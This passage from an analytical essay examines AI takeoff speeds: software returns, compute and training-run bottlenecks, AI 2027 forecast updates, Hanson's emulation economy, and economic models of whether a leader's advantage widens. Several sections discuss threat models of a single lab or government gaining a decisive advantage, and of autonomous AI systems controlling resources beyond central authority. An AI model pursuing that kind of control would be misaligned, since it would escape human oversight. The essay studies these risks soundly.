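| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 19 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 17 |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 10 |

With a threshold of two years, the cases in the middle of the table are close to the line between fast and slow. But the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r. Tadepalli's baseline rate of efficiency progress, which comes from years when humans did most of the research, implies a doubling about every nine months, so a first doubling of three months assumes that automation immediately triples the pace. If the first doubling took nine months instead, every takeoff in the table would last more than two years. If it took one month, every takeoff would be fast, including the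 chess case, in which progress slows throughout. A takeoff can therefore be fast even if r isn't above 1, as long as the initial speed-up is big enough for the lab to make a thousandfold gain before diminishing returns slow it too much.

Tadepalli also argues that r alone is not enough, because it equates many mediocre AI researchers with a few excellent ones. Tadepalli's model instead has two quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the lab gains no additional AI labor. Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough.

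Tadepalli measured the first quantity by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as timed on skilled humans. That length has been doubling about every four months since 2023, and capability appears to be improving more than fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a minimum of 1. It is less clear that efficiency is improving fast enough. Efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research staff by 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives the 1.07 in the table.

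When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than everything else in the model combined. Progress accelerated in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of the rate's range and in 85 percent of those from the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so disagreement among forecasters is unsurprising.

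### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers could think of ideas much faster than a lab could test them. Testing takes chips, and a software explosion by definition doesn't add any. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it includes only the chips that run the AI researchers.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the growth rate of effective compute takes perhaps two to three times as much algorithmic progress. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. By the same square rule, shortening the first doubling in the simplified series from nine months to three would take nine times as much research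 labor, and shortening it to one month would take 81 times as much.

The rule also changes the value of r that a lab needs. Past estimates mostly come from years in which labs added both researchers and chips. If r is the return to doubling both, and the lab can now double only its labor, research input rises by the square root of 2 instead of by 2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. None of the central estimates in the table is that high. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is an estimate of the return to thinking work alone, so it would be a mistake to discount it again.)

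However, better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If software that is twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs double after all, and r only has to exceed 1. This argument is strong for experiments of a fixed size, but much weaker if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, because each gain in efficiency then goes into a bigger experiment instead of more experiments.

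The data don't settle whether the experiments that matter have to keep up with the frontier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labs can substitute labor for computing power. In one version of its model the two are substitutes, so more AI labor could make up for a shortage of chips. They are strong complements in the version where experiments have to keep up with the frontier, and extra labor soon adds little.

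Recent progress at the AI company Anthropic is strong evidence against only the most pessimistic view, that extra labor is nearly useless without extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the company's pace of progress roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, while the growth of its training compute did not speed up. Davidson finds it more plausible that chips limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but a doubling can't test that. Some algorithms might also work only at scales that no one has reached, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips would never find them. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not accelerate after full automation.

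If software progress were limited to several times today's pace, there would be no explosion, but takeoff could still be fast. At five times today's pace, software would double every 1.8 months and improve a thousandfold in 18 months. At three times today's pace, the same improvement would take 30 months.

Training runs are a separate constraint. A better algorithm improves an AI workforce only once the lab has a model that uses it, and a new leading model takes about three months to train. Suppose the workforce in the simplified series improves only once every three months, when a new model arrives with everything discovered since the last one. With r at 1.2 and the same initial pace of research, a thousandfold gain then takes 30 months instead of 19, which changes the takeoff from fast to slow. With r at 3.6, it takes 15 months instead of 8, and the takeoff stays fast. Progress now comes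 in steps, and with r at 3.6 the fifth model is about 300 times as efficient as the fourth. That would be two and a half years of progress at tenfold a year, which is large but well short of a jump.

Labs can avoid part of this delay. Fine-tuning and other improvements to a finished model take days or weeks, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected techniques of this kind are equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 5 to 30. Better algorithms might also shorten the training runs themselves. Still, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its own model to count the training that a lab needs before it can use its software gains, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

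### Keeping the gains inside one lab

A software explosion favors whoever already has the most AI chips and the best algorithms, because it needs nothing else. Davidson and colleagues therefore think it would most likely happen in the United States. In an AI-technology explosion, the leader would also depend on chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

A lab with a fifth of the world's AI chips needs software more than four times as efficient as everyone else's to get more from its chips than the rest of the world combined gets from theirs. In the simplified series with r at 1.2, a constant three-month lead would make the lab's software twice as efficient as everyone else's at the start, about 6 times after ten doublings and more than 80 times after twenty. So if the lead held, the lab would overtake the rest of the world before completing ten doublings, or roughly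 a thousandfold gain.

The first way to hold a lead is secrecy, and labs already guard even indirect evidence about their algorithms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

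A lab can also use its best AI internally before selling access to it. Besides secrecy, one reason to do this is that chips running AI researchers can't serve customers at the same time. But waiting reduces the revenue that pays for the lab's next chips.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a temporary lead could become durable because AI will help build smarter AI. Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the bottleneck estimates, argues that this doesn't follow, because self-improvement would help anyone with access to the latest model, even if they didn't build it. Suppose a lab uses its first generation of AI to build a second, and the second to build a third. If a rival can then use the third to build a fourth, the rival takes the lead without having paid to develop the second or third.

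The obvious reply is that the leader wouldn't let a rival have the third generation. It could keep its best model inside the company and release a weaker one, or one that is strong only at narrow tasks. It could forbid customers to use its model to build competitors, though how it would enforce this is less clear. It could also limit each customer's usage, which would help if automated research requires huge numbers of copies of the model. Labs already do some of this. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of some of its models, partly so that rivals can't train on it, and has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs.

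Given these replies, Whitfill's argument still holds if the leader sells its best AI or someone steals it, but not if the leader keeps the model to itself until the takeoff ends. Keeping it from others is much easier for eight months than for 27, so an r that makes a takeoff fast also makes it more likely to stay local.

A stall would weaken the leader even if nothing leaked. If software gains run out after three orders of magnitude, as in the bumpy scenario, a rival three months behind reaches the same plateau three months later, and the leader's software advantage disappears. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those months to get something the rival couldn't copy, such as most of the world's new chips.

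### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of this kind of takeoff. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to build the next and uses its strongest systems for internal research before releasing them. China steals the weights of one model, the files that contain everything it has learned, but has fewer chips to run it on. As the systems become hard to understand and control, the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down. The story is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation of either course.

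The story is a useful test case because it gives dates. It runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, so the takeoff is fast. It is also smooth, because research speeds up with each generation and no single discovery accounts for most of the progress. Control is harder to classify. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, if the AI turns out to be aligned, power goes by default to a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch. The group is too divided to be a crushing dictatorship, but it is still very small.

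The AI 2027 team thought their scenario was on the fast side. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities.

For a while, events seemed to support this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they had predicted was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would have lasted nearly two years, from late 2027 to mid-2029, and a modest further delay would have made it slow.

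The group's forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added new methods, including one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, but changed the dates only slightly.

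The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would put the two milestones less than a year apart, which points to a fast takeoff.

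The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. They take it to imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their original scenario. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

They checked the new dates with several methods. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgment put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. They got late 2027 by extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

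The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company over a short period. The modelers don't know why their model was wrong in August, and they describe their analysis of it as highly preliminary. The model's speed forecasts depend on r and on how much experiments need chips, and a single year of faster progress is little evidence of what either will be once humans are no longer involved in the research. Davidson, looking at the same evidence, is less confident than the modelers that progress will keep accelerating.

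Their update supports a fast takeoff more strongly than a local one. They think that if an American lab trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself. Whitfill's follower would then have its third generation without buying it. The leader would still own more chips, but the value of that advantage would depend on how quickly the follower could get more of its own.

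## Growth models of a smooth, fast takeoff across the economy

A smooth takeoff could also be fast without any project pulling ahead, if the whole economy grew very rapidly. The most detailed version of this scenario is Robin Hanson's emulation economy, which he describes in *The Age of Em* and in papers on long-run growth. Hanson assumes that the first machines to replace human workers wholesale are brain emulations, and applies ordinary supply and demand to a world full of them. Most emulations live in a few dense cities, and a typical one thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy might double every month.

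### Workers from a factory

People can build machines quickly, but they can't quickly produce more people to use them. Hanson (2012) points out in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that one person with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. Emulations remove this limit. Someone still has to train the first one for a job, but its owner can then make a million trained copies. The same argument applies to any robot that can do most human jobs.

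In the standard formula, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor, A is the level of technology, and α is often about one third. If labor is fixed, doubling capital raises output by only about a quarter. But if computers can supply the labor, doubling capital doubles labor too, so output also doubles. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes the resulting loop, in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

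This makes steady exponential growth possible but doesn't determine how fast it would be. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of its output, as is roughly true today. Even if the economy reinvested everything it produced, it would take about two years to double. To double in a month, each unit of capital would have to produce about 25 times as much. Copyable workers would help, because factories could run day and night with as much skilled labor as they could use, but the gap is large. Hanson's case for doubling times of weeks or months therefore relies heavily on history.

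### The next growth mode

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. It also includes the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings while it lasted | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | About 16 | – |
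| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | At least 9.2 | About 140 times |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The doubling time for industry is shorter because, in his model, the world is still partway through a long transition from farming to industrial growth. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

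These three numbers agree much more closely than the evidence justifies. Hanson also fits a model in which industrial growth comes in two stages, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits the data about equally well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 for the first model, but it implies that the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson prefers the first model, but most of its apparent precision comes from counting the industrial revolution as one transition instead of two.

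He also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model would have given an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, very close to the later estimate, but would have dated the transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. So its growth rates may be more reliable than its dates. But the test used a transition that was already under way, so it provides little evidence about whether there will be another.

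It isn't clear that history consists of separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could show continuous acceleration. Hanson tried fitting a single hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent and predicted infinite output in 2004. However, a hyperbola has fewer adjustable parameters than a model with separate modes, so it should fit less well.

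### Whether the emulation economy is smooth and fast

According to a later version of Hanson's paper, each past growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. If output doubled every month, growth of that size would take eight or nine months, roughly in line with Hanson's guess that the whole emulation era would last a year or two. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience each of those years as a thousand years.

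If a takeoff requires a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, it lasts ten months with monthly doublings and about five months with doublings every two weeks, both of which are fast. But Hanson has also described an economy that doubles "every few months". If each doubling takes three months, the takeoff lasts two and a half years, which is slow by the two-year convention.

The whole transition would take longer than the takeoff. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, growth first becomes noticeably faster in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

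A larger economy of human-like minds could still count as superhuman, because takeoff is defined here by research ability, and a huge number of very fast researchers could do far more research than humanity. This holds even if Hanson's scenario is, as Yudkowsky told him, "just more of the same but faster". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would together be a superintelligence.

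The growth is smooth if it comes from many factories, computers and small improvements, none of which is worth ten years of progress by itself. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that mental work is so varied that human brains might still do some of it long after computers do most of it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, classifies Hanson's view as one with no discontinuity, doubling times of weeks to months, and capability spread among many systems.

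### Why one project might not outgrow the rest

In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson described how a race to emulate the human brain might go. Once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from them what to avoid. When one group finally produces a sane and cooperative emulation, investors pour money into its competitors. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects competitors could follow the successful approach without starting again. He doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

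The leader then has to make its emulation cheap enough to sell. A few insights might bring large savings, but Hanson expects most savings to come from many small improvements, and another project might find more of them than the leader does. Selling emulations makes leaks more likely, but the revenue is probably too large to refuse. Buyers need months or years to get regulatory approval and reorganize their work. The emulations also need computers, energy and land, whose owners share in the growth. Even people who can no longer earn a living could do well if they owned property or shares, which would gain value as the economy grew.

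But a one-year lead is enormous in an economy that doubles every month. Twelve doublings multiply a project's size by about 4,000. If a billion-dollar project could grow at that pace by itself, it would go from about a hundred-thousandth of world output to about 4 percent in a year. A government program that started at 1 percent of world output would end the year about 40 times as large as the rest of the world combined. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if the leader starts small or cannot grow that fast without everyone else.

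In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, argued that the leader could do it alone. Once an emulation costs less to run than an engineer costs to hire, he wrote, the project can copy its own engineers, who already know its secret design. Computing power then becomes the main limit. In Shulman's model, the project gains knowledge at a rate of h × e, where h is its stock of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Better knowledge raises e, creating the same software feedback loop as in a lab run by AI. Ten times the hardware makes the whole process ten times as fast.

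Shulman thinks a government could give the project much of the country's computing power. He very much doubts that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A firm that avoided nationalization could pay for computers by selling music, games and books without revealing who had made them. Its workers could all be copies of a few people with the same aims. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that evolutionary pressures could favor groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

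Hanson replied that Shulman was ignoring opportunity cost. A firm that uses its own emulations gives up the rent that someone else would pay for them, so they aren't cheap just because the firm made them. If buying from oneself were a big advantage, companies would join huge cooperatives, but conglomerates are often less efficient than separate firms. The economist James Miller added that a rival with a worse design could borrow the money to catch up if investors expected it to succeed. Hanson also doubted that copies would cooperate so well, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

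The point about opportunity cost is convincing only if the leader can rent out its emulations without revealing how they work. Shulman replied that if renting them out would soon end the leader's monopoly, they could be worth much more doing research for the leader, which seems right. Hanson's argument fits a firm in a stable market better than a government afraid of losing a war, but he saw no good reason to assume such a war. Shulman's scenario also requires the project to acquire a great deal of computing power quickly, and whether it can depends on how emulation becomes possible.

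### Which technology arrives last

An emulation requires a detailed scan of a brain, models of how its cells behave, and computers that can run the result. If computers are the last of these to become good enough, there is little spare computing power when emulation starts. If scanning or cell modeling is last, computers may already have improved for years beyond what emulation needs.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes an argument about AI in general from *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so early growth can be only about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the bottleneck, there will be spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, and the makers can run many copies immediately. Sandberg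 concludes that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sharp. He notes that brain emulation could have the same overhang if slow progress in neuroscience delays it.

Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) describes a case where computers are the last technology that emulation needs. A group with $300 million rents roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours and gets an emulation that thinks at a tenth of human speed. It is useless as a worker, but it shows everyone that competitive emulations are coming. If an emulation costs a thousand times as much as the worker it could replace, and computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues report, emulations would become competitive about 17 years later. This could happen much sooner if Hanson is right that developers would easily make them several orders of magnitude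 more efficient.

Growth still starts slowly in this case because new emulations need new computers. Even if the computing power available to them quadrupled every year, it would take five years to double ten times. The takeoff would be fast only if the emulations soon helped to produce computers much more quickly. So this order best supports a smooth, global takeoff, but it doesn't by itself support a fast one.

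A sudden start is more likely to stay local if scanning comes last than if modeling does. If scanning comes last, the first group to complete a scan can run it on many idle computers, while rivals need to make their own scan or get hold of that one. If modeling comes last, many groups might already have scans and would need only knowledge that could leak in a single document.

| Last technology | Situation when emulation first works | Most likely combination |
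|---|---|---|
| Computers | Few copies, high costs, years of warning | Smooth, slow, global; fast if emulations quickly speed up computer production |
| Scanning | Idle computers, very few usable scans | Jumpy, fast, local; global if the scan spreads |
| Modeling | Idle computers, perhaps many scans | Jumpy, fast, global; local if the models stay secret |

A sudden start also requires a large jump. One emulation on an idle computer wouldn't produce ten years of the world's research progress, but a million copies might. In Hanson's account of the race, developers spend a long time cutting costs after the first success, which would make the jump smaller even if neuroscience came last.

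*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) gives estimates that help in guessing the order. Running one emulation would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. The emulation would think at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of human-level thought would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human's. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, it would close a hundredfold gap in about 11 years. But the expert estimate cited in the paper puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Twenty years of the same improvement would make computing more than 3,000 times cheaper, so neuroscience would come last and the gradual start would be unlikely.

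Modeling may be harder than scanning. With better equipment, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, with one or two thousand people processing the tissue. A rich country could manage an industrial project of that size. It's less clear how to learn the rules by which brain cells change over hours and days, because the methods that show individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. If modeling does come last, Hanson's economy would more likely begin with a jumpy, fast takeoff, possibly a global one.

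The estimates also suggest that AI will be able to do nearly all research long before emulation works. Hanson's argument about copyable workers would still apply, but the order of scanning, modeling and computers would not. AI has its own overhang because the chips used to train a system can usually run many copies of it. This makes the start more abrupt than if each copy needed as much hardware as training, though the overhang need not amount to ten years of progress.

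### Factories that build more factories

The chip production loop could also run across a whole economy, with AI workers at every stage and many firms each owning a part. A mining company buys robots, a robot maker buys chips, and a chip maker buys power and metal. Each grows by selling to the others, and no company has to be good at every stage.

Such an industry could grow explosively, in the economists' sense, without producing a fast takeoff. Coefficient Giving's report sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30 percent a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 2.6 years, and ten doublings take 26 years. Research ability might grow faster than the economy as a whole, but that would require some other cause, such as rapid software progress.

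Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these models depend on one parameter having an exact value. When AI replaces all labor, output depends only on accumulated capital and can be written as A × K^α, with α now equal to 1. If α is even slightly less than 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly more, output heads for infinity.

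This is a serious objection to forecasts of endless growth, but a takeoff might need only ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. Suppose all output goes into more AI workers and machines, whose number initially grows at a rate that would double it in a month. A thousandfold increase then takes ten months with α at 1, twelve with α at 0.95, and about 21 or 22 with α at 0.8. All three takeoffs are fast, and a slow one would require much stronger diminishing returns or much slower initial growth.

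Physical bottlenecks are a bigger problem because they affect the initial rate. Someone has to dig foundations, pour concrete, install machines and test the first products, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the time concrete takes to set. Genewein and colleagues expect physical experiments and the manufacture of better chips to slow AI's self-improvement. Shulman imagined automated nanotechnology that could double in well under a week, but nobody has built such an industry. Hanson admits it is hard to see in detail how the world economy could double every two weeks. He suggests computer hardware as a partial precedent, but its doubling time was one to two years.

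The best reply is that construction is slow today partly because workers and machines are scarce, and that many factories can be built in parallel. An economy with abundant AI labor could also choose designs that are quick to build instead of cheap to operate. These seem like good reasons to expect growth well above today's, but much weaker reasons to expect monthly doublings. If physical limits kept the doubling time above two and a half months, ten doublings would take more than two years and the takeoff would be slow.

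### Large populations of AI agents

Capability might also come from many AI agents working together, even if no single agent is far beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human organizations, which can solve problems that no individual could. Agents could divide a project into parts, specialize, and form fully automated companies. They could also trade in markets, using prices and auctions to decide which agent does what. In that case, superintelligence could be a property of a very fast economy that nobody designed as a whole.

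Specialization could create another feedback loop, because it saves resources that can be used to run more agents, and a larger population makes further specialization worthwhile. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with the same books. But they think that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialization is often superficial, since many are the same general model with different instructions. It is an open question how much more a group of near-identical agents could gain.

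A takeoff through large populations of agents could still be local, because all the agents could be copies working for one company. Genewein and colleagues note that AI agents could exchange information much faster than people, so one chief executive could, in a sense, talk to every employee and avoid many layers of management. Hanson makes a similar point about emulations, with an example of a 341-employee firm in which one emulation running 21 times as fast replaces the top 21 bosses. If the difficulty of coordination is what stops companies from growing without limit today, easier coordination weakens one of the main reasons to expect many companies.

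The AI researcher David Krueger expects a much less centralized takeoff, which he thinks is more likely than an intelligence explosion confined to data centers. He imagines that companies racing to build better AI will let their systems run businesses, manage investments, design machines and decide which other AIs to trust. The fastest way to compete may be to create many new systems that specialize, process data locally and communicate selectively. The result would be an ecosystem of artificial life-forms that control more and more of the world's resources, with no central authority.

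Krueger's argument depends on specialized, independent systems outperforming one large model with many copies. Today, companies mostly train big general models and adapt them with instructions, though he thinks this is inefficient. The systems would also have to make their own decisions, because a developer that could update them all or switch them off would in effect be running a single project.

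### Conditions for staying global

Suppose a leader starts with a share x of the world's productive resources and doubles them every d months, and everyone else starts growing at the same rate L months later. From then on, the leader has x / (1 − x) × 2^(L/d) times as much as the rest combined. The takeoff stays global as long as this ratio is below 1. With monthly doublings, a leader that starts with 1 percent needs a lead of a little under seven months to overtake everyone else, while one that starts with 20 percent needs two months.

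This means the technology has to spread within a few doublings, and falling prices alone might not spread it fast enough. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of an AI workload falls fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years, but still about $60 million in two. In a fast takeoff, rivals would therefore need to buy access, copy the leader's methods or steal its models, instead of waiting for older models to become cheap.

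Regulation could slow this spread. Hanson uses a low-regulation world as a reference point for economic analysis, without claiming that governments will leave the technology alone. If every country delayed the technology together, the takeoff could become slow and stay global. But if one country with 1 percent of the world's resources allowed it and the others waited a year, monthly doublings could leave that country with most of the world's productive capacity. Foreign owners might still control much of that capacity, so the takeoff would be local only if the government took control of it or one firm owned most of the industry.

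Ownership matters more than the number of different minds. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies of about a thousand people, and each group of copies helps and regulates its own members. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 0.1% of the population, far short of a majority. Copies of the same thousand people could work for thousands of rival employers, or one firm might come to own most of them. Competition would prevent this only if other owners could get equally good workers and enough computers to run them.

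Growth could stay global even if others were slow to copy the leader, provided the leader still depended on other people's mines, power plants and chip factories. The owners could then demand a large part of the gains. They would have much less bargaining power if the leader could replace them as suppliers within a few doublings, or if a government could seize their assets.

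## Economic models of a smooth, slow takeoff with and without a lasting leader

In a slow takeoff, rivals have more than two years to copy the leader, so a lead probably won't last unless something keeps renewing it. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. His argument relied mainly on secrecy, but he later realized that a lead measured in time shrinks as the whole field speeds up, unless the leader makes most of its progress itself.

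This correction leaves open how strong the renewing forces are. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo lists several besides secrecy. A company known to be ahead finds it easier to attract talent and investment. Its product may improve as more people use it and supply data. It can also lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out. Kokotajlo had thought these forces made a lead more likely to grow than to shrink. After finding his mistake, he thought they would have to be very strong to preserve the lead of a project that relied mostly on public research.

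Long-term secrecy is also expensive, because competitors can sell their best AI and spend the revenue on chips. But a leader could sell access to its AI without revealing its methods, as search engine companies do. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the whole economy and give the money to one secret project, whose budget would then grow along with everyone else's. This is probably the most plausible way to sustain a slow, local takeoff through secrecy, although the government couldn't tax its foreign rivals.

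### A model of gaps that widen or close

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report by the economist Tobias Sytsma, models the contest between renewal and catch-up mathematically. Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader could dominate the world by force.

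The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive their methods are, including their AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labor they use. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centers and power available to run AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

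The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once it fades, the gaps depend mainly on six parameters, all yearly rates. The last two columns give Sytsma's values for two illustrative cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up, positive in an intelligence explosion | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
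| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| β | How strongly deployment improves technology, through learning by doing | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | How strongly better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

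If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment matter for whether the gaps widen:

- yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz
- yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

With the "stable gap" values and a technology gap of 1, better technology adds 0.4 a year to the deployment gap and catch-up removes 15 percent of that gap a year, so the deployment gap settles at about 2.7. Learning by doing then adds 0.2 times that, or about 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while catch-up removes only 0.15, so the technology gap widens. If λx and λz are both negative, this happens whenever βρ is greater than λxλz. Here βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225.

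So Sytsma's "stable gap" would not be stable with plentiful hardware. It is stable because hardware is scarce. The leader then can't run more AI than its chips allow, and the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap in the loop:

- yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔh
- yearly change in Δh = μΔy + λhΔh

Here Δy is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Δy equals Δx + Δh, because the leader earns more from better technology and from running more AI. Extra hardware therefore raises income, which pays for more hardware, so the hardware gap closes at a rate of 0.10 a year instead of 0.15. With a technology gap of 1, the hardware gap settles at 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. Learning by doing then adds 0.10 a year to the technology gap, while catch-up removes 0.15, so the technology gap closes.

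With scarce hardware, the general condition for the gap to widen is βμ > λx(λh + μ). In the "stable gap" case, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the economies converge. In the "development flywheel" case, the sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the economies diverge, even though the follower catches up faster on all three dimensions. The parameter τ, which sets how strongly a hardware shortage holds back the leader's plans to deploy AI, doesn't appear in either condition.

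Convergence can be very slow. Solving the equations for the "stable gap" case gives a half-life of about 32 years, so a twofold advantage would still be roughly 1.6-fold after 20 years. A slow takeoff could be over by then, with the original leader still ahead, even if the follower would eventually catch up.

The gap widens faster in the "development flywheel" case. Once growth settles into its long-run pattern, the advantage is squared about every 4.5 years. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, and passes a hundredfold after about 12 years.

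### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times. About 21 percent of the runs were on a path to convergence. Another 28 percent were diverging but hadn't reached a hundredfold gap in income per person by year 20, and the remaining 51 percent had.

A longer head start made the gaps bigger but hardly affected whether they widened. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one, but the share that converged stayed at 20 to 22 percent. This is because the equations are linear, so the size of a gap never determines whether it grows or shrinks. Slow investment mostly delayed large gaps instead of preventing them.

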